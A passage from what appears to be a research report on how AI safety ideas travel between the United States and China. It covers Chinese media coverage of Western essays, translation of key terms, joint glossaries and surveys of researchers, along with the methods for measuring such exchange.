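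The best-known Chinese venue is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a yearly government-backed event with a trade fair, speeches and forums, some of them on safety. Reviewers choose the papers at NeurIPS, but the Shanghai organisers invite most of their speakers, so the list of foreign speakers depends on whom they want to hear as well as who is willing to come. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could escape human control, spoke there in 2025. He works in Toronto, so a count of American speakers would leave out the most famous safety advocate on the programme. A count would also need to separate people who travel to Shanghai from those who appear by video, and safety researchers from company executives.

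The safety hub at Tsinghua University, which opened in July 2026, could allow longer contact between researchers than a conference. According to Labenz, speakers at the launch named hubs in Berkeley and London as their models. In those cities, safety researchers from different organisations share offices and can discuss a project long before anyone writes it up. The speakers' remarks are evidence that this way of organising research has spread from West to East, a flow that citation indexes do not record.

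The hub's launch doesn't mean that foreigners will work there. The hub could publish how many researchers visit, where they work and how long they stay. An analyst could then check whether visitors and hosts later write papers together, and whether they had done so before the visit. The total number of days visitors stay is a better measure than the number of visitors, because ten people who each stay for three months would probably learn more from their hosts than a hundred who come for an opening ceremony.

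Americans also have reasons to hesitate about such visits. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was a communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. In June 2026, Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, an American citizen and Myanmar expert, over accusations of endangering national security, according to the Reuters report on the new border rules. His case did not involve AI, but any researcher it deters from visiting will not appear in records of visits.

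## Translation and intermediaries into Chinese

Most Chinese readers of Western safety writing depend on intermediaries, who can work fast. On 3 April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released "AI 2027", a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Within a day AI Era (新智元), an account on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers, had published a Chinese summary. Sina Finance, a financial portal, and The Paper, a state-run news site, carried the same article. On 4 April someone asked about the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where discussions of it eventually drew nearly 200,000 views.

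A full Chinese translation of "AI 2027", made with Google's Gemini, had only 105 views later that month. Most people who learned of "AI 2027" in Chinese therefore read a shortened version, and the people who shortened it chose what to include. AI Era's timeline, for example, left out every event involving China.

### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Calvin Duff analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. AI Frontiers published the results in May 2026.

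| Essay | Main argument or subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) | The United States should keep its lead with an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | hundreds of thousands |
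| "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and others (2025) | A US–China race to superintelligence | over 20 | over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei (2026) | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | over 20 | over 1 million |

Duff suggests that coverage grew because advanced AI had become a bigger subject in China, perhaps after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The dates support this only weakly. "Superintelligence Strategy" came out a month before "AI 2027" but received less than a third as much coverage, so something other than timing must explain that gap. An article about an essay may also have little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness", for example, had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making large returns.

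The readership figures are rough. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. WeChat shows any count above 100,000 as "100,000+", so analysts have to guess the size of its largest audiences. Total views also overcount readers, because someone who opens three articles about Amodei's essay adds three views.

Specialist WeChat accounts, mainly AI Era and Synced (机器之心), produced the best summaries. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. State-affiliated organisations took little part, though The Paper covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

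Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on "The Adolescence of Technology". Some were warmer, such as AI Era, which summarised the essay the day after its release and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he supports limits on chip exports to China and the essay presents the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. AI Frontiers calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic. The neutral majority is weak evidence of sympathy, because news summaries usually take no position, and it doesn't show what readers thought. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car already going over a cliff. Other users dismissed "AI 2027" as close to science fiction.

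### How to do a content analysis

A content analysis turns a set of texts into counts. The analyst chooses search terms and dates, searches each platform, removes duplicates and writes a set of rules for sorting the texts, called a codebook. One or more coders then apply the rules to every text.

Small choices in the codebook can greatly change the results. Duff found that 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, but nearly always in passing. Requiring a full paragraph on the subject would have given a far lower figure. The results also depend on how duplicates are counted, since AI Era's article on "AI 2027" could count as one source or as three.

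A second coder shows whether other people would apply the rules in the same way. Simple agreement between coders is misleading when most texts fall into one category, so analysts often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders each labelled 85% of texts neutral at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Duff's article reports no second coder, so the 85% may depend on one person's idea of neutrality.

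The sample may also be missing the most outspoken posts. If authors or censors deleted them before Duff's search, the remaining coverage would look calmer than the original discussion. An analyst could test for this by saving copies of posts on the day a new essay appears and checking a month later which ones are gone.

No public search can reach private WeChat groups, internal company reports, or people who read the English originals. The newsletter *Concurrent* interviewed one such reader, an engineer called H who leads an open-source project at a large Chinese technology company. According to *Topology of 'China AI'* (2026), a repost of the interview, H reads X and debates on the English-language forum LessWrong before driving to work. Readers like H may be few, but they are more likely than the average WeChat reader to build or test a frontier model.

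Duff chose four prominent essays, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese media treat an ordinary safety paper. They also lack a baseline. A busy technology account publishes several articles a day, so 20 articles about an essay could be many or few compared with coverage of a new chatbot. Counting articles about a few model releases from the same weeks would provide that baseline.

### What Chinese versions leave out

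Sources on "AI 2027" mentioned US–China competition in 60% of cases, and those on "The Adolescence of Technology" in 18%. The overall figure was 43%, which implies about half for the other two essays if each source covered only one essay. The essays themselves may explain much of the difference. The US–China race drives the plot of "AI 2027", so it is hard to leave out, but a writer can summarise most of the risks in Amodei's essay without naming China.

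Some changes were small. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". The Chinese outlet 硅星GenAI wrote about people misusing AI to seize power but left out Amodei's statement that the Chinese government might do so. The most revealing case is Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large financial news provider, which published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay, including the general discussion of authoritarian misuse, but cut the paragraph that singled out the CCP.

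Duff thinks the state probably didn't order these changes, because the originals are freely accessible in mainland China and some Chinese sources discuss the sensitive passages openly. Writers and editors may have censored themselves to avoid trouble, as an earlier LessWrong post about "AI 2027" argues. They may also have thought their readers cared more about new technology than geopolitics.

Self-censorship explains the Wall Street News translation much better than a lack of interest in geopolitics does. An editor who found the subject dull would have little reason to remove that one paragraph while translating almost everything else, or to replace "CCP" with a longer and vaguer phrase. Many Zhihu users complained about how "AI 2027" portrayed China, so some readers clearly cared about the subject. Readers' tastes are a more plausible reason for the light coverage of "Superintelligence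 Strategy", which is mainly about deterrence, but that topic is also politically sensitive, so self-censorship could explain it too. A short summary that leaves out China along with many other things also fits both explanations.

An analyst could test whether self-censorship or readers' tastes better explains the omissions by marking every passage about American politics or the CCP in the originals, then counting how many of each kind remain in Chinese versions of similar length. If half of the passages about American politics remained but only a tenth of those about the CCP, self-censorship would be the likely cause. If both kinds remained at the same low rate, readers' tastes would be the more likely cause.

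The omissions also affect the finding that coverage was neutral. Someone who reads the edited version of Amodei's essay learns about the danger of losing control of AI but not that Amodei regards their government as an adversary. This may make the argument easier to accept, and a writer who has removed that view has less to object to.

### From foreign debates to Chinese rules

Duff argues that Chinese technology writers may influence officials and AI companies, and cites research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment on how foreign ideas enter Chinese regulation. Sheehan starts with the finished rules and traces each requirement back to its origins. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

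- events that create a need for new rules;
- the priorities of Xi Jinping and the ideology of the party;
- a "world of ideas", in which academics, journalists, think tanks and companies debate solutions;
- the party and state bodies that write the rules.

Proposals can move back and forth between these layers. Foreign debates enter mostly through the world of ideas, as in the early Chinese discussion of deepfakes. In February 2019, a video that put one actress's face on another went viral in China. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first article, from August 2018, covered a US military project to detect fake videos. Another cited a video by Carnegie, Sheehan's employer. By April 2019, legislators had announced a ban on using such techniques to violate people's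 rights over their likeness.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. An academic who follows foreign debates can therefore bring a foreign idea into a regulation without publishing anything about it.

American scholarship sometimes reaches Chinese policy through several intermediaries. Chinese sociologists who studied food-delivery workers drew on American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who analyses algorithms as a form of culture. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used the sociologists' research in an article about delivery apps whose deadlines pushed riders to run red lights. The article caused a public outcry, and in August 2021 the CAC published draft rules with provisions to protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers who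 worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted those provisions. A citation database could record the sociologists' use of Seaver's work but none of the later steps.

Companies can also be intermediaries. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, published a report that described American and European proposals on deepfakes. It also argued that the word "deepfake" (深度伪造) was unfair to useful technology and suggested "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead, a term that had never appeared in state media. In January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China used the term in the title of a draft regulation, which covered far more kinds of AI-generated content than deepfakes. Sheehan could not establish how the term came to be used in the regulation or whether the report had widened the regulation's scope.

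The origin of China's algorithm registry, where companies must file information about certain algorithms, is also uncertain. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's public directory of algorithms used by city agencies. The two systems publish similar descriptions, although China's covers companies rather than government bodies. The Chinese government already kept registers of websites and blockchain services, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a register of algorithms in 2016. The New York directory may have influenced the design, but the idea could have come from within China.

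Sheehan's work shows that this route exists, but the rules it traces date from 2021 and 2022 and deal mainly with online content and consumer protection. It doesn't show that essays about superintelligence have reached regulators in the same way. To test that, researchers would need to find a requirement about loss of control in a Chinese rule and trace it back to such essays, ideally with help from the people who drafted the rule.

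In a newer example, Xiao Qian wrote an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy* shortly before the American and Chinese governments were due to hold talks on AI. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which takes part in unofficial talks with Americans. The article quoted Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, on the need to act on the risks of AGI. In September 2026 CISS posted a Chinese translation, so Hassabis's warning reached Chinese readers through an English article by a Chinese academic. The article identifies its source only as a July blog post, so a search for the post's title would miss the article.

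### Books, a forum and a survey

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came out in Chinese in 2015. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) was available by 2021 as *AI新生*, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), about threats to humanity's future, was translated as *危崖*. According to *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a growing group of people working on China and global risks helped bring about the Russell and Ord translations. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) followed in 2023 as *人机对齐*.

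In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of AI devoted a full day of its annual conference to a forum on AI safety and alignment, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton spoke by video. Chinese researchers could hear the arguments directly from Western speakers rather than through excerpts chosen by journalists.

That October, a team led by researchers at Peking University published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, first in English and later in Chinese. It organizes hundreds of papers, many of them Western, under four goals the team defined: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A student who learns the field from this survey may later cite it instead of the original papers.

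Concordia AI works in both languages. It helped organise the Beijing forum and in 2023 published a Chinese-language report on the risks and governance of frontier models. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes that Concordia also hosted safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, was once affiliated with GovAI, where Duff carried out the study of Chinese coverage, so the people who bring these ideas into China and the people who measure their spread share some of the same networks.

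### How "alignment" became 对齐

The usual Chinese word for alignment is 对齐 (*duiqi*), a literal translation that means lining things up, such as text against a margin. Engineers already knew the word. Machine translation researchers used it for matching words between two languages, and employees of Chinese technology companies use it for making sure colleagues agree on a goal.

Nobody seems to have established who first used 对齐 for AI safety, but the titles above suggest it became standard around 2023. The Chinese title of Russell's book doesn't use it, while those of Christian's book, the Beijing forum and the Peking University survey, all from 2023, do. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably helped spread the term, because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF and Chinese developers now had a commercial reason to discuss the method.

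An analyst who searches only for 对齐 ("alignment") will also find papers on matching words, images and sounds, and a search for the English word has the same problem. Adding "large model" (大模型) or "values" (价值观) to the search removes many irrelevant papers, but it also excludes safety papers that use neither term.

Even when translated precisely, "value alignment" doesn't specify whose values an AI should follow, so a Chinese paper on it, like a document on *anquan*, may be about political content, preventing serious harm, or both.

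### Two glossaries for one set of terms

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS. Participants noticed early on that the lack of shared definitions made it hard to understand each other's views precisely (Brookings webinar, 2025), so they decided to write a glossary.

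The American and Chinese sides each wrote their own definitions for what is often called a joint glossary. The American list is in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the first Chinese list is in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms, all about risk, and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They added "loss of control" (失控) in January 2026.

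Publishing the definitions in parallel makes disagreements visible that a single agreed text might have hidden.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or deceptive | Something fails to follow set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it |
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action | Divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds |
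| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, can judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a properly tested weapon | Not an official military term; people confirm critical steps, such as the target and the strike |

If a chatbot breaks its rules but its developer can correct it or switch it off at any time, this could count as loss of control under the Chinese definition but probably not under the American one. Two people counting loss-of-control incidents could therefore get very different totals from the same records. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also states that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, although Chinese researchers had been writing about the danger for years.

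The different definitions of autonomous weapons could matter in a negotiation. For the Chinese experts, an unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately and can learn to do things that people didn't expect. A weapon that chooses its own targets but can be recalled by an operator is autonomous by the American definition, but it doesn't meet all five Chinese criteria. If both governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons", the Americans might think the ban covered this weapon and the Chinese might not.

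A definition can also differ from normal usage in its own language. The Brookings glossary defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a far more extreme outcome. A Chinese reader who learned the term from the book's translation, *危崖*, would misunderstand an American using the Brookings definition.

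The glossaries are less useful for technical safety research because most of their terms are military. The American one has no entry for "alignment" and mentions "misalignment" only as a cause of losing control. China Focus praises the glossary's definition of "frontier model", but the American list has no such entry. China Focus also points out that there is no formal process for bringing the definitions into the work of America's standards agency. The glossaries' main use so far is to help participants in the talks, and anyone comparing documents from the two countries, notice when the same term has two meanings.

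### The case for translating slowly

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wanted effective altruism to spread but argued against translating its ideas too soon. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members also work on AI safety. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018), Todd, who had lived in China for almost a year, warned that a poor first version of an idea can become fixed because early articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change. Todd also warned that a badly presented idea may attract censorship in China.

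Todd gave examples of bad translations. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by only one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Todd recommended starting with conversations among a few people who knew both the ideas and the culture. They could then write something new for Chinese readers, perhaps quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi instead of a modern Western philosopher.

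Todd later commented that the essay's advice might be too negative for smaller countries with similar cultures. Todd had become more favourable to expanding into other languages, but still wanted a capable team of native speakers to lead the work.

The advice is hard to apply to public writing about AI. AI Era summarised "AI 2027" within a day, so delaying an official translation only ensures that someone else's version comes first. Authors could instead release a good Chinese summary alongside the English text. They would still have to decide how to handle passages on the CCP, since a complete version might not circulate in China.

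The evidence is mixed on whether the first Chinese versions of terms and summaries become fixed. "Deepfake" was the established term in Chinese policy discussions, yet the CAC adopted "deep synthesis" less than two years after Tencent proposed it. Few safety researchers have Tencent's influence, however. Errors in the first summaries can spread. Several early Chinese articles gave the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages, when it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

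An analyst could measure the effect by listing the errors and omissions in the first Chinese summary of an essay and looking for them in later articles. Errors are better evidence than omissions, because two writers may independently cut the same sensitive passage but are unlikely to invent the same page count. If the errors still appeared a year later, after accurate versions had become available, they would strongly support Todd's warning.

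## Surveys and interviews of researchers

Surveys and interviews can cover the reading and conversation that citations don't record. They can also show what researchers in each country believe about the risks of AI and what they would be willing to share.

### What makes answers comparable

A survey needs a defined population, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, so that readers can tell whom the answers represent. It also needs a known response rate, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of safety researchers in each country use methods from the other country. If American researchers who use Chinese methods are twice as likely to respond as those who don't, while Chinese researchers are equally likely to respond whether or not they use American methods, the survey results will be 57% in the United States and 40% in China.

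Wording can matter just as much. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. If two English versions of a question can produce such different answers, a slightly loose Chinese translation could make researchers who agree appear to disagree. Questions about *anquan* are especially risky, so it is better to describe the harm, such as an AI system that people can no longer control.

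Surveys need to record both where researchers come from and where they work. In the 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), 39% of respondents had first degrees from Asia but only 12% worked there. A result for "Asian" researchers in that sample mostly describes people working on other continents.

### Surveys of conference authors

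The most striking regional difference comes from a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median forecast for human-level AI was 28 years among researchers with first degrees from China and 76 years among those with first degrees from the United States. The gap between Asia and North America as a whole was 44 years.

Grace and colleagues repeated the question in October 2023. They wrote to authors from six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The gap may have narrowed partly because the overall forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047. The two gaps are also between different groups, and "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, so the newer figure is weak evidence about China in particular.

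Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). 23 people with Chinese first degrees gave an average rating of 2.53 to keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, compared with 2.19 among 31 people with American first degrees.

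This is weak evidence that Chinese-educated researchers cared more about alignment. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 18, and Zhang and colleagues asked about 13 issues. Only the gap on bias in criminal justice, which concerned American-educated respondents more, is statistically significant by a standard test. One significant result in 13 is about what chance would produce if the two groups held the same views.

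Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effects of education and workplace separately. Across all the issues, people working in the United States gave ratings 0.20 points lower than people working in China, while an American rather than a Chinese first degree made almost no difference (0.03 points). The workplace effect was not significant after a correction for testing many variables. It also depends on very few people in China, since *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which uses the same sample, counts 209 residents of the United States and 21 of China. Still, if the effect is real, a survey that records only first degrees would miss it.

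The 2019 survey is also one of the few to ask what researchers would share. In it, 84% of respondents said a general description of a method must be made public every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The question was about publishing for everyone, so it doesn't show whether Americans would withhold a safety method from China, or Chinese researchers from the United States. Answers about trust suggest that some might. American-educated respondents trusted the Chinese government, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba significantly less than Chinese-educated respondents did. They also trusted Western companies less.

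### Surveys inside China

For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid questionnaires in China between May and July 2021. "Strong AI" meant AI that equals or surpasses people at everything. 77% of respondents thought people should develop it and 68% thought it would pose a risk to human existence, which means many must have held both views.

Zeng Yi and Sun Kang posted the survey publicly and shared it through WeChat, so it has no response rate and sampled only people who saw the link. AI scholars made up 14% of respondents, and another 15% worked in AI development. The overall percentages therefore mostly reflect people outside the field, who were more likely than AI specialists to see an existential risk.

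About nine in ten participants in this survey expected strong AI at some point. The full report gives 89% as the total for every date on the list, from the earliest to "after 2120", and the most popular choice was 2050. The summary misleadingly says that around 90% found a date after 2120 "more promising" for strong AI, and this version has spread. Zeng and Sun nevertheless treat the figure as a sign that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign scholars do. The conference surveys found the opposite for researchers educated in China.

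The survey is also out of date, because it predates ChatGPT. In April 2023 Zeng's group followed it with an online questionnaire about the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published the results in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University through online forums open only to current students. This gives the survey a clear population, though not a response rate. The main results were:

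- 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm;
- 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it;
- 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7% agreed;
- 35% supported a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it;
- 17% worried that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% did not.

These figures are safer to quote than those in the article's opening summary, which gives 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation. The digits before the decimal point seem to be missing there. Corvino and Li also repeat the mistaken claim that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's participants expected strong AI only after 2120.

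Corvino and Li adapted many of their questions from American polls, in which between 51% and 61% of adults supported a pause. The students were less supportive, but they were also younger and better educated than the American respondents and answered a year later, so the difference may have little to do with nationality. A fair comparison would require asking students at Stanford and MIT the same questions in the same month.

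Two features of the survey may have influenced the answers. Corvino and Li replaced "transformative AI", which has no natural Chinese equivalent, with "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which doesn't imply that AI will change society. Students also had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made them cautious on political questions. On the two topics Corvino and Li identify as most political, regulation and cooperation with the United States, the majority agreed with the Chinese government.

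### The same questions in both countries

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put the same questions to researchers in both countries and published the answers side by side. The closest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which analyses 4,260 responses to a survey emailed to 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the analysed responses are 4.3% of the invitations.

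Among respondents who named the country they worked in, 25% (roughly 940 people) chose the United States and 8% (roughly 300) chose China. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, but both are large enough that a comparison could detect a difference of about seven percentage points. The questionnaire was only in English, which avoided translation problems but probably reduced participation by Chinese researchers who are less comfortable in the language.

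| Survey | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Information about China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 17% | 21 residents |
| Zeng and Sun | 2021 | 1,032 | unknown | about 150 AI scholars |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | results for Asia by first degree |
| Corvino and Li | 2024 | 1,028 | unknown | students only |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | about 300 workers, not reported separately |

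The results of these surveys are not directly comparable because the questions differed. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers worldwide to name their single greatest worry, and 3% named existential risk. Zeng and Sun asked their Chinese participants whether a hypothetical technology would be dangerous, and 68% believed it would pose an existential risk. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity but worries more about unemployment would count towards the 68% but not the 3%.

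Surveys of risk specialists include even fewer people from China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 91 gave their region as North America and 17 as Asia. Even if all 17 worked in China, a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

### Comparing public statements

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by prominent people in both countries. For China, they searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They prioritized officials, senior academics and others likely to advise the government. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

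Chinese and American statements both expressed concern about AI that rapidly improves itself or escapes human control, and interest in international cooperation. They differed on other matters. A Chinese standard warned of content that violates "core socialist values", while American statements described the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which then had no Chinese counterpart.

These statements can't show how common the concerns were, because Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. The same search could produce a full page of quotations from each country even if 5% of experts in one and 60% in the other shared these concerns. Wasil and Durgin say that their method was subjective and not comprehensive.

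The choice of sources adds to the problem. The American section quotes Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, because he testified to the US Senate. The Chinese section quotes a paper by Peking University computer scientists on the catastrophic result of an "intelligence explosion". If this is the 2021 article that drew heavily on Bostrom, the two countries appear to agree partly because the Chinese paper repeats a Western idea.

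Public statements may also differ from private beliefs. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party line and sometimes repeat official messages whether or not they agree. Similarly, the head of an American company who testifies to Congress may want to influence regulation.

Later comparisons have not solved the selection problem. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) more systematically coded 44 American and Chinese documents by the risks and policies they discussed, and rated the agreement on each as strong, moderate or weak. But it analyses only the topics with strong or moderate agreement, because its purpose is to find subjects for talks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, collects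 encouraging statements. It quotes Zeng Yi, who also appears in Wasil and Durgin's collection and ran the 2021 survey, so these three sources are not independent evidence of Chinese concern.

### Interviews in 2026

Interviews allow follow-up questions, but the recent ones come from small and unknown samples. A Chinese safety professor told Nathan Labenz of Cognitive Revolution that colleagues didn't read "AI 2027" because it was "too political", but this was a secondhand account. It could be true even though the essay has a large Chinese readership, since professors are a tiny part of that audience. It may also understate what the colleagues read, because people who consider an essay too political to discuss may not admit to a colleague, or in a survey, that they have read it.

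Labenz also asked repeatedly whether anyone in China was working on a distinctly Chinese form of alignment, perhaps based on Confucian thought, and found nobody. One professor said this was because today's researchers are engineers who never studied traditional philosophy. But *Flames*, the Shanghai AI Lab benchmark, had tested models on benevolence and the Doctrine of the Mean in 2023. The people Labenz asked may not have known about it, or may not have thought a benchmark counted.

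Accounts of company attitudes also conflict. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues for the Asia Society, an American organisation, describes conversations around the World AI Conference in July. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving labs less computing power for safety tests. They may be right, but Chinese labs would want more chips in any case.

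Paul Triolo wrote in the same publication that safety thinking at Shanghai AI Lab was moving beyond compliance towards testing models throughout their development. The two accounts are compatible if Graylin's describes commercial developers and Triolo's a state-backed laboratory. Neither writer says how many people the visitors spoke to or how they chose them. Company attitudes may also be changing, since ByteDance announced its alignment department three months later.

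### Asking who uses the other side's methods

No published survey seems to ask researchers directly whether they use safety methods from the other country. Zhang and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with safety research in general, and 15% chose the highest rating, for which the questionnaire gave the example of having worked on the topic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research. Neither question distinguishes Chinese from American research.

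A survey could name specific work, such as Constitutional AI, Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, and ask respondents whether they had read about it, tested it or used it in the past year. Including an invented method would show how many respondents claim knowledge they don't have. The survey should go, in English and Chinese, to researchers in both countries who have published safety papers. Randomly assigning some bilingual respondents to each version would measure the effect of translation. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the countries would take about 400 responses from each, or some 2,600 invitations in each at a 15% response rate.

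Answers from company staff would be the most valuable, because Chinese companies publish little about how they train their models. These answers would also be the hardest to get, since employees may need permission to respond and some may not want to admit relying on a rival country's work.

List experiments are a standard technique for asking such sensitive questions. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "My team uses an American safety method". The difference between the two averages estimates the share for whom the sensitive statement is true, without revealing anyone's answer. But the method needs a very large sample. If the counts typically vary by about one statement, 200 people in each half would give a margin of error of 20 percentage points. Reducing it to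 five points would take about 3,000 in each half, probably more people than work on frontier safety in China. A survey of this community would need another way to protect respondents, such as having an organisation that both sides trust collect the answers and publish only totals.

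## Testing whether rivalry has reduced the exchange since 2022

Exchange between American and Chinese researchers can shrink because governments restrict it, because researchers become wary of it, or because each side finds more of what it needs at home. The last could happen without any rivalry. Dates help to tell the causes apart, since a restriction can't have caused a decline that began before it.

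### What the governments did

American scrutiny of researchers with Chinese ties intensified in 2018. That August the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved at least 214 scientists, about 90% of them with links to China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It brought 77 cases, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), many of them against academics who had not declared Chinese affiliations or income. The department ended the campaign in early 2022, months before the chip controls began, so comparing the years before and after 2022 can't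 measure its full effect.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. Because these controls cover hardware rather than papers or co-authors, they can reduce research exchange only indirectly, for example by leaving a Chinese lab without the computing power for a joint experiment. In 2026 an American order limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. Counts by affiliation would miss part of the order's effect because they don't record nationality.

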